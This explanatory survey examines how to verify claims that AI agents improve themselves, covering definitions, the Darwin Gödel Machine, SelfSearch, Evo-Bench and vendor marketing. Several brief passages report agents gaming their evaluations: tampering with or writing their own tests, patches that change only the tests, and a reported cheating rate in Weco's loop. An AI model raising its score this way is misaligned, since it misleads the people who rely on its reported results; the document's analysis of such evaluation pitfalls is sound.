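# Verifying public claims that deployed AI agents improve themselves

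## What a claim of self-improvement asserts

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it work through a task in many steps by calling tools, reading the results, and deciding what to do next. Companies that build agents increasingly describe them as self-improving, meaning that the agents get better through their own activity, without waiting for engineers to rebuild them. Researchers have studied this idea for decades. In its strong form, called recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and then is better at making the next improvement. These terms have no settled meaning, though. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some leading developers count any AI feedback on improving a model as self-improvement, while others reserve the term for an AI that pursues improvement with full autonomy.

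A typical case is Duet Autopilot, a program launched in June 2026 by Decagon, which sells customer-service agents to businesses. Autopilot reads an agent's conversations with customers, finds the ones that went badly and proposes edits to the written procedures the agent follows. Jiang (2026) wrote in *Introducing Duet Autopilot* that the program also gets better at this job, "so each cycle produces higher-quality updates than the last".

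That sentence could mean several things. It could mean that the customer-service agent resolves more requests after the tenth update than after the ninth. It could mean that the tenth update added more than the ninth did, which is a stronger claim, since an agent that improves by the same amount with each update also gets better every time. It could mean that Autopilot has become a better editor and would now write better updates than the June version would, even for an agent new to both. Or "higher-quality" might describe what human reviewers think of the edits, since Jiang also wrote that a person must approve every change before it reaches customers. One of these readings can easily be true while another is false. Reviewers can grow more lenient while the edits stay the same, and even an excellent edit will add little to an agent that already resolves nearly every request.

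### The agent and its updates

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give definitions precise enough to work with. They write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and Σ for the scaffold, which is everything around the model. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". The scaffold Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ) consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Control logic is the code that routes, schedules and constrains what the model does. While it works, the agent also has a temporary state Xₜ, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan. X can change the agent's behaviour a great deal during a task, but it usually disappears when the task ends, and Ren and colleagues do not count it as part of the agent's configuration.

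Self-improvement is then an update to the configuration that the agent's own activity brings about:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

In the formula, πₜ is the agent's policy, the behaviour that θₜ and Σₜ jointly produce. The procedure E runs that policy in a context Cₜ, such as a stream of customers or a set of practice tasks, and yields a learning signal, which can include records of what worked, criticisms and proposed edits. The update rule U uses this signal and the history of earlier configurations to make a lasting change. If U changes only θ, the model itself has learned, whereas if U changes only Σ, the same model now works inside a different scaffold. Autopilot's edits to written procedures are changes to Σ.

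The two most important conditions in this definition are that the change comes from the agent's activity and that it lasts. When an engineer rewrites a prompt or a vendor swaps in a newer model, the improvement doesn't come from the agent's activity, so it isn't self-improvement. An agent that retries a failed task until it succeeds doesn't meet the second condition, because it has altered only X.

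Ren and colleagues' definition allows U to be an outside training procedure, provided the agent's own behaviour generated the data. So an agent counts as improving itself even if its makers collect its transcripts every month and train the next version on them. A customer who hears "self-improving" probably imagines less outside help than that.

The equation also doesn't require Aₜ₊₁ to be better than Aₜ. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do data-driven scientific research, compared agent systems before and after they had updated themselves. Across 24 updated states, the overall change on 20 test tasks ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half of the states had got worse. All 24 did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. Some improved overall despite doing worse on 12, because large gains on a few tasks outweighed the losses. So a company can show that its agent changes itself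 and keeps the changes without showing that the agent improves.

### Four kinds of change

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studies how 114 research papers support their claims of self-improvement and distinguishes four things a system can change.

The smallest thing an agent can improve is its answer to the current task, which is called within-run refinement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called "outcomes", in which a developer writes a rubric, a separate grader checks the agent's work against it, and the agent tries again if the work falls short. Anthropic reported that this raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. That is a real gain, but the agent starts its next task unchanged.

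A persistent update changes the weights, prompts, memory, tools or code that an agent uses in later tasks. The same announcement introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agent's memory between sessions. Anthropic used the phrase "self-improving agents" for dreaming and described outcomes only as self-correction, which matches the distinction that Chen and colleagues draw. Many companies are less careful about this distinction on their product pages.

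The third kind of change is to the improver, the part of the system that proposes and makes the changes. Autopilot, which improves Decagon's customer-service agents, runs on the same sort of written procedures as they do, so it can edit its own. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction among skills, the reusable routines that an agent saves for itself. Object-level skills act on the task, such as a game-playing agent's routine for collecting wood, while meta-level skills act on the agent, for instance by rewriting a prompt or creating a tool. An agent that improves its meta-level skills is therefore also changing its improver.

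Last, a system can change how its success is judged by changing the tests, the rubric or the judge. Jiang wrote that Autopilot also updates its set of test conversations automatically as new ones come in. This makes sense because old tests may not cover new problems. But scores from before and after such a change aren't directly comparable, since a pass rate can rise because the agent improved or because the test got easier.

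An improver that a system can edit is not thereby an improver that gets better, and it helps to keep the design of a system apart from its results. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, deal with design. They set four criteria for what they call recursive self-design:

1. There is a target AI system whose code, prompts, tools, memory or workflow one can inspect and modify.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes, as opposed to human authors or random perturbation.
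3. An external task or utility function evaluates the proposals, and the result influences which ones survive.
4. The survivors can serve as starting points for later rounds.

An agent can improve itself without changing its model's weights, but Li and colleagues want more than tuning. They regard a new retry count or temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) as weak evidence of self-improvement. They regard a new editing tool or a new way of summarising context as stronger evidence, because these change the basic way the agent handles tasks.

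They then rate four research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of its descendants, fully meets all four criteria, though the outer procedure that decides which descendants to explore stays fixed. Gödel Agent, which revises its own logic while running, partly meets each criterion. STOP, which applies a program-improving program to itself, fully meets the criterion for feedback-directed selection, but only part of the system can change and the number of rounds is limited. ShinkaEvolve uses language models to mutate programs under an explicit evaluator, so it also fully meets the selection criterion, but it mainly evolves the programs rather than the engine that improves them. These are qualitative ratings of the systems' designs, so a system could meet every criterion and still get worse from one generation to the next on every task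 its feedback does not cover.

### What the loop sees and what it does not

All of these systems run some version of an improvement loop, a repeated cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. The development signal is the score or judgment used to decide which changes to keep. It can come from unit tests, customer outcomes, another model's evaluation, or the agent's own.

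The development signal is poor evidence of improvement because the loop selects for changes that raise it. MiniMax, an AI developer, described a run in which its M2.7 model spent more than 100 rounds modifying a scaffold without human help. In each round, the model studied failures, changed the code, ran evaluations, and used the results to decide whether to keep or revert the change. The run ended with a 30% improvement on "internal evaluation sets". If the loop also used those sets to decide which changes to keep, the 30% is a development score, and how much of it would carry over to new tasks is unknown.

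Held-out tasks are those that no person or program has used to select a change, a version or a setting. Engineers who try ten finished versions on a benchmark and publish the best one have used the benchmark for selection, even if the loop never touched it. A sealed test is a held-out test that the loop never sees, so its contents cannot get into any memory or prompt.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes offline evaluation, the usual way to put this into practice. The system first learns on training tasks. The evaluators then turn off updates and give it held-out tasks, so any gain on those tasks must come from what it had already learned. How the training and held-out tasks are related determines what kind of transfer the test can detect.

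Fresh tasks still need a grader, human or automated. Chen and colleagues ask for one that does not share the systematic errors of the development judge. If the loop was guided by a model judge that overrates long answers, the agent will have learned to write long answers, and the same judge will overrate them on held-out tasks too.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that papers on self-improvement make. One is that the product, meaning the agent that comes out of the loop, got better. The other four are about the process.

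| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final agent outperforms the initial one | Scores of both on held-out tasks, with equal evaluation budgets and an independent grader | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation | Gains build up over successive rounds | A score for each retained round on one fixed set of held-out tasks | Development scores for each round; a single test at the end |
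| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when someone reruns it | Two or more loop reruns from the same start, with held-out scores and the spread between runs | Repeated tests of one finished agent |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better agents than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers get the same starting agent and budget, and evaluators compare the agents they produce | A better final agent; the mere ability to edit the improver |
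| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | A few good rounds; accelerating development scores |

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a loop's agent scores 40 on a sealed test at the start, then 52, 51, 52, 50 and 52 over five rounds. The product improved by 12 points, but the gains did not accumulate, because the whole improvement came in round one. If the scores had instead been 43, 46, 49 and 52, the gains would have accumulated in that run, but they might not in another. Four reruns from the same start might finish at 39, 41, 40 and 42, in which case the good run succeeded because of a few lucky proposals. Testing the agent that scored 52 another twenty times would not reveal this, because those tests measure how much one agent's score varies, not how much the loop's results vary between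 runs.

Even if results improve over the course of every rerun, the improver itself may be unchanged since the first day. A fixed editor that keeps finding faults will make the product better, and its gains will accumulate and be repeatable. Chen and colleagues point out that many useful systems work this way, and a company that sells one does nothing wrong unless it claims that the editor is improving too.

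Larger gains in later rounds don't show that the improver got better, because the size of a gain also depends on the agent's starting state. Chen and colleagues give a small counterexample. Suppose an agent has two possible states, A and B, which both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to the agent in state A and 0.8 to the agent in state B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later gain is eight times as large, even though the two improvers are equally good. Smaller gains can mislead too, because gains shrink as an agent nears its ceiling, even if the improver keeps getting better. The swap test therefore requires an identical starting agent, since agents with equal scores, like A and B, can still gain different amounts from the same improver.

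A successful swap test does not establish the more modest claims, because a later improver can beat an earlier one from the same starting point even if the agent accumulated no gains over its actual history.

A claim of compounding improvement requires the most evidence, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a further control for it. An improver that has already been updated once produces two revised versions of itself from the same starting point, one using the knowledge it has since acquired and the other with its earlier knowledge frozen. Each version then improves a learning procedure, and fresh, matched learners try out the results. The version with the new knowledge must outperform both the frozen-knowledge version and the improver it was revised from. Without the frozen-knowledge version, one could not tell whether experience had made the improver better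 at improving itself or whether any second attempt would have done as well.

Each of these claims also has a scope, which is the range of tasks on which someone has tested it. Where a company credits the loop for a gain, the claim has a comparator, which is what the same computation or money would have achieved without the loop.

### Four marketing sentences

MiniMax's statement that its loop "achieved a 30% performance improvement on internal evaluation sets" is a product claim. Verifying it requires tests on held-out tasks, but not evidence that gains accumulate or that the loop produces better improvers, because MiniMax claims neither in that statement.

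Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes an agent that "gets more capable the longer it runs". Read literally, this means that improvements accumulate with use, which fits the proposed mechanism, since the agent saves skills and memories for use in later sessions. Testing the claim would require scores on the same tasks after, say, a day, a week and a month of use, along with scores from a frozen control, an unchanged copy tested at the same times. The control is needed because Hermes works with models from many providers, and a user who switches to a stronger model will see better results even if the agent has learned nothing.

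According to its website, Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, "keeps getting better the more it is used". The site reports an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 12,000 customers, rising by 1% every month. The wording again asserts that improvements accumulate, and it names use as the cause. The figures support the rise but do not show that use caused it. On an earlier page that gave the average as 54%, Intercom mentioned that its AI group runs hundreds of experiments, and improvements that engineers find by experiment are not self-improvement as Ren and colleagues use the term. Fin may well be getting better, but it is unclear whether Fin itself contributes much to the improvement.

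Writing for Decagon, Sreenivas (2026) says in *Why we built Decagon Duet on Agent Operating Procedures* that when Duet, the system that includes Autopilot, edits its own procedures, "each iteration makes the next one faster and more precise". This is a claim of improver gain at every step, and so is Jiang's sentence about ever better updates, on its most natural reading. Sreenivas also calls the process "compounding improvement", which is a stronger claim in the terms of Chen and colleagues because the gains would have to grow, not just recur.

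Decagon's published tests mostly address claims other than self-improvement. *DuetBench* (Lin, 2026) compared Autopilot with trained human agent builders, which shows how well Autopilot improves agents but not whether it has become better at doing so. In September, *DuetBench-2* (Lin, 2026) reported that one large customer's resolution rate had risen from 30% to 55%, which is a product gain. It listed measuring how much each cycle improves the next as a remaining challenge.

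None of the four sentences mentions repeatability, but vendors constantly rely on it. Jiang promises that Autopilot "allows your Decagon agent to self improve", but a prospective customer reading this has not yet run the loop. Each new customer's deployment reruns it from a different starting point, so one success elsewhere is weak evidence of how the next will go.

Even on a good test, an agent's score can rise for reasons other than self-improvement. People may have added scaffolding or made the improvements themselves. The agent may be using more computation on each task or running on a newer model. Chance can raise a score, especially when someone picks the best of many noisy results, and so can long tuning against one benchmark. An agent that writes its own test, or can tamper with it, may raise its score without getting better at the work.

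## Agents that rewrite their own code, and how much they gain

An agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that writes software can also rewrite its own scaffold. Such systems are "self-improving" in a more literal sense than most commercial products are. Their makers have published enough detail to show how large the gains are and, partly, where they come from.

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2024, is an early example. Its improver uses a language model, whose weights never change, to rewrite other programs and then itself. According to Li and colleagues, STOP chooses among new versions of the improver by "meta-utility", an estimate of how well each one improves other programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a score doesn't always reflect the skills that self-modification requires. An improver might, for example, become good at tuning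 small algorithms but remain bad at editing itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own code, and its developers test it on coding tasks. Modifying its own code is also a coding task, so they assume that an agent with a better score will also be better at modifying itself. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real agents in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

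### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The run begins with a single agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple on purpose, so that any improvement would be easy to see. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent produced so far.
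2. OpenAI's o1, a separate model, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, along with the official tests and their results.
3. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue.
4. The parent treats the issue as a coding task and edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
5. The system tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the archive's top two faces another 140.
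6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent follows a formula. Each agent i has a weight

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the share of tasks it solves and nᵢ is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent at 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight also drops to 0.05. The system therefore favours strong agents without giving up on weak ones.

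The agents could edit any of their own Python code, including prompts, tools and workflow. People had fixed the model's weights, the archive, the formula for choosing parents, the prompt for o1, the benchmarks, the sandbox and the time limits.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes the improver self-modifying. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as refining its own implementation. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) classify its task-solving agent as evolving but its improver as not evolving, because a separate procedure makes the diagnosis. Roughly half of the improver could change, since the agent that made the edits evolved while a fixed model decided what to edit.

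### The gains and how far they carried

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in open-source Python projects. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of those tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. These results date from 2025, and current models have long since surpassed the scores.

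The SWE-bench figure is a development score, because the loop used results on the same tasks to choose parents. The Polyglot results give some idea of how much this matters. On the 50 Polyglot tasks the loop used, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose by 16.5 points, almost a third less.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter check, testing each of the two best agents on the benchmark it had never seen. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. So the improvements from the SWE-bench run generalized much better than those from the Polyglot run.

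Swapping the model also gives mixed results. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent's scaffold raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a bigger gain than with the model it had evolved on. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, and when Zhang and colleagues switched it to each of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. They conclude that the improvements generalise across models. That seems right for the SWE-bench agent, but most of the Polyglot agent's gain appears to have been specific to o3-mini.

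The loop's results are also fairly repeatable on Polyglot, where testing was cheap. Three runs gave a mean score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report only one run on SWE-bench.

### What the gains depended on

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
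|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: the top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench when its improver was kept fixed. So 19 of the 30 percentage points it gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 it gained on Polyglot, did not depend on changing the improver.

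The other 11 points on SWE-bench are harder to interpret. The full system cost $22,000 and the fixed-improver version about $10,000, and without reruns on SWE-bench one can't tell how much of the gap is luck. On Polyglot the gap was 10 points, which is large compared with the spread between the three runs, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. But the full system also had more working agents to choose from. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of its children (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26 of 80) under the fixed improver. Breaking fewer children could itself count as being a better improver. A swap test would be needed to show whether the full system also proposed better changes.

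The archive, which people designed, made a larger difference than self-modification did. Without it, the agents kept rewriting themselves for the whole run and gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The version without the archive always built on the latest working agent, however badly it scored, so one poor edit held back every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from cycles 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on the top scorer would probably have abandoned both.

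The edits that helped were mostly sensible fixes to crude tools. Later agents could view a range of lines instead of a whole file, and replace one passage without rewriting everything around it. They also made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best. Li and colleagues also list retries when the agent's patch was empty or changed only the tests, and summaries of the conversation when it grew too long for the model. Implementation mattered as much as the idea, since two agents tried to build a finer editing tool and one scored 23.3% while the other scored 40.5%.

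Making several attempts and picking the best also uses more computation on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones.

Several later systems keep the general design but change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues place in the same line of work, guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a whole. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can base an edit on its own attempts at several tasks or on another agent's attempt at the same task, whereas earlier systems used one agent's attempt at one task.

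### Searching without scores

Most of the expense in such a loop comes from testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. In SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues omit benchmark testing from the loop, so the agent sees no benchmark tasks or scores while it rewrites itself. It receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of two earlier editing sessions, which show the editing agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what went wrong. It looks through those records for a weakness, edits the code to fix it, and checks that the change works. The edited agent then does the next round. For instance, if one agent struggled to read a long log, its successor might build a tool for searching logs.

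Yang and colleagues ran two lineages of agents side by side for ten generations, telling one to add capabilities and the other to get better at changing its approach when a plan fails. Each lineage could read the other's records. Before the runs, people fixed the models, the program that passes messages between model and tools, the resource limits and the prompts, which Yang and colleagues had refined over several pilot searches. They ran the experiment once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek's V4 models, each time using a stronger model for editing and a cheaper one for the tasks.

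| Benchmark | GPT-5.6: start | GPT-5.6: two final agents | DeepSeek V4: start | DeepSeek V4: two final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

All twelve results are held-out, since none of the scores influenced the search and Yang and colleagues tested the last agent in each lineage rather than picking the best one. Ten are higher than at the start, one is equal and one is lower. The gains are small in absolute terms. The largest is 10 more tasks out of 89, and a 5-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is 6 more out of 120. Yang and colleagues ran only one search for each pair of models, and they say that further work is needed on whether the gains are consistent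 across independent searches.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two DeepSeek agents solved more tasks than the starting agent and cost 14% to 21% less per task.

Yang and colleagues also report that an agent found by a search costing $4.03 solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks. That ties with OpenAI's Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same DeepSeek model. But the test used a higher reasoning setting than the results above, and Yang and colleagues give no score for the starting agent at that setting, so it is unclear how much the search improved the agent's score. The $4.03 excludes the cost of later testing.

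An ablation tested whether the improver needed to change by having the starting agent make every edit. The two final DeepSeek agents averaged 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and the two GPT-5.6 agents averaged 74.6%, compared with 76.2%. The direction agrees with the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation, but the differences are weak evidence because they come to only 7 and 4 solved tasks out of 240 attempts, again from one search each.

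Search guided by scores did about as well as SelfSearch. Yang and colleagues built two conventional loops that tested each new agent on ten SWE-bench tasks. With DeepSeek, the better loop reached 86.4% on the remaining 110 tasks, and both SelfSearch agents reached 87.3%, a difference of one task. This suggests that an agent can find many of its own faults just by trying to edit itself. It doesn't show that scores are useless, because ten tasks give a very coarse development signal.

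### AIDE² and Evo-Bench

Weco, a company founded in 2023, sells a research agent called AIDE, which searches through candidate machine-learning programs and refines the promising ones. In its 2026 system AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the research agent itself, according to the description of *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a talk by Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang. Newsletters brought Weco's July report to a wider audience. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) says the run took about 100 steps of the outer loop over eight days. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) says the agent went through seven versions without human attention and beat two years of hand-tuning in about a hundredth of the time.

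Two years is about 90 times as long as eight days, but that ratio compares calendar time and leaves out what either effort cost. Weco's outer loop scored the inner agent on a metric that the agent could not see, which makes cheating harder, and The Innermost Loop reports that cheating fell from 63% to 34%. But the metric was hidden only from the inner agent. If the outer loop used it to decide which versions to keep, it still guided the agent's development.

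*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on held-out tasks. It tested how well nine language models can improve a scaffold. Each model started with a scaffold that had only a shell tool and a way to submit an answer, edited it repeatedly, and could check its progress on 160 tasks. Another model, the same in every case, used the scaffold to do the tasks. Huang and colleagues then froze the scaffold and tested it on 448 tasks that were not used during editing.

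The best editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score by 16.6 points, from 29.7 to 46.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 45.8. A scaffold built by human engineers scored 47.5. The editors worked inside a fixed scaffold of their own, so the system making the edits did not itself improve.

Most of that gain came from search tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol added 32.8 points on search, 11.0 on general agent tasks and 3.2 on office work. If the five source benchmarks count equally, as the published totals imply, search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points. The starting scaffold scored only 11.7 on search, and the models editing it gained most by working out how to navigate the web. On office tasks, which need particular procedures, two of the nine models made the scaffold slightly worse.

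The tasks were also unusually favourable to this kind of improvement. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher, and at each level of difficulty they preferred those most responsive to scaffold quality. That is reasonable for comparing editors, but a customer should expect a gain of less than 16.6 points on an ordinary mixture of work.

### Where the gains flatten

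A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and this alone forces gains to shrink eventually. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put the point formally. If quality V lies between 0 and 1, and round t of revision adds at least ηₜ on average, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

where V(z₀) is the quality at the start. An agent that starts at 0.2 has 0.8 left to gain, so at most eight rounds can add 0.1 each. Any loop that keeps improving on a fixed benchmark must therefore slow down at some point, and a flat curve doesn't by itself reveal whether the loop has run out of ideas or the model has reached its limit. Nor is the fixed benchmark a peculiarity of a few systems. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator.

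Scores level off well below 100%. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the version with a fixed improver improved early and then quickly tapered off. The full system was still producing record scores after cycle 56, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved it further. In Evo-Bench, models found good structures early and then made changes that hurt performance. Because Huang and colleagues tested each model's last scaffold, these late mistakes could lower the final score.

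SelfSearch has no scores for its intermediate generations, but its records of tool use give some indication of which changes helped. In the first two generations, the GPT-5.6 agents gained the ability to replace exact passages of text, which the two final agents used on 77% and 79% of benchmark tasks. From the sixth generation on, the agents spent much of their effort on a tool for reading records of earlier editing sessions, but neither final agent used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. The tool may have helped the agents edit themselves, but it did not directly help them with the benchmark tasks.

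Agents can also resume improving after a plateau. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that searches for solutions to mathematical and programming problems and revises its own search procedure. On one geometry problem, it went 35 attempts without a new record until it began giving each attempt a time allowance based on its parent's. On another problem, it was stuck for 41 attempts until it began showing its workers the code of the strongest other candidates. These cases suggest that the obstacle was the search procedure, not the model. But long searches sometimes get unstuck by luck, and a frozen control that kept the old procedure would show how often. *Organon* also reports that in seven runs all the progress came after the first self-modification, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because that modification typically came after only four attempts.

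In a much larger experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent four rounds to fix a software issue, while the agent's own code stayed the same. They made 1,650 runs, using 55 issues, two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five repetitions. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, and in pilot runs the rate of improvement had already collapsed by round 1. The results are little evidence of how soon a loop that rewrites the agent will stall. Even for refinement within a run, the cause of the shrinking gains is uncertain, because the issues still unsolved in later rounds were fewer and harder.

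Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a fixed model sets a ceiling on an agent's quality, equal to the best that any scaffold the model could build would reach. In their account, rewriting the scaffold can bring the agent closer to that ceiling but cannot raise it. They acknowledge that this argument rests on assumptions. To test it, they propose, but have not run, an experiment that holds the model fixed, adds scaffold features one at a time, and measures both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries.

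Existing results show that the model matters a great deal. The best SWE-bench scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 33.0%, 50.0% or 59.5% depending on which of three models ran it. That 26.5-point spread is nearly as large as the whole gain from the self-improvement loop. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but lost to them with a middling one.

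It is less clear how much depends on the model that writes the scaffold updates. Agentic AI's *Harness Self-Evolution* describes a 2026 study which found that writing good updates and benefiting from them are separate abilities. According to AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack*, the choice of model to write the updates made a difference of at most 3.1 points in that study, while the benefit varied much more with the model that used them. In Evo-Bench, by contrast, the best and worst editors finished 10.4 points apart. That gap may be larger partly because Evo-Bench's starting scaffold was very bare, which left a good editor more to build.

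Comparing results from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the model matters more than self-modification. Yang and colleagues based their starting agent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's, keeping the same two kinds of tool but adding a library of instructions and changing how the agent runs. They drew their SWE-bench tasks from the same pool. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent started at 20.0%, and 80 cycles of self-modification raised it to 50.0%. With 2026 models, Yang and colleagues' agent started at 75.0% or 81.7%, and ten generations of SelfSearch added about 1 and 5 points.

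## Agents that keep memories, prompts and skills, and how much they gain

Most products that companies call self-improving save text for later use, either notes on past jobs, revised instructions or skills, and leave the code and the model unchanged. For example, Decagon's Autopilot edits procedures, and Anthropic's "dreaming" reorganises an agent's memory. Ren and colleagues point out that such updates are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights.

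According to *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which applies the idea to an educational agent, whether such an agent improves depends on how it produces its edits and which stored entries it sees on the next task.

### Self-correction and its limits

Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, came before most of today's systems. Self-Refine is a form of within-run refinement in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed writes down what went wrong and reads the note before it tries again. In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) call these notes transient, in contrast to the lessons that later systems carry from one task to another.

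Both methods rely on a model's ability to tell what is wrong with its work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Their scores fell on every benchmark, according to the summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). The summary also mentions a likely reason, which is that models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple cases. A model that cannot find its mistakes will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Outside feedback did help, such as the results of running code or checking a claim with a search engine.

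Today's models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model checks itself. But they help explain why later methods use evidence from outside the model, such as test results or error messages, when it is available. Later methods also save lessons from one task for use on different ones.

### Three ways to store a lesson

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that evolves an agent's prompts. Developers supply simple starting prompts, practice tasks, a scoring function that can also return comments, and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA sets aside some of the practice tasks for validation and then repeats four steps:

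1. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates. To qualify, a prompt must have the best score so far on at least one validation task, and prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be picked.
2. It runs the agent with that prompt on a few of the other practice tasks and collects the records, scores and comments.
3. A language model reads all this along with the prompt, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
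4. The agent tries the same few tasks with the new version. If the score rises, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

When GEPA has used up its runs, it returns the prompt with the best average validation score, and every later task receives that prompt. In one case, the starting prompt for a search step was one line asking for a query. The evolved version has sections on purpose, strategy and common mistakes, and includes advice such as searching for a whole region's population when the first search found only a small parish's.

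On held-out test questions from six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2 and that of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 31 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but less than 6 on three of the others. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B's weights by reinforcement learning, using 24,000 runs per benchmark. This added 3.7 points on average, compared with 9.6 for GEPA, which used about 3,900 runs.

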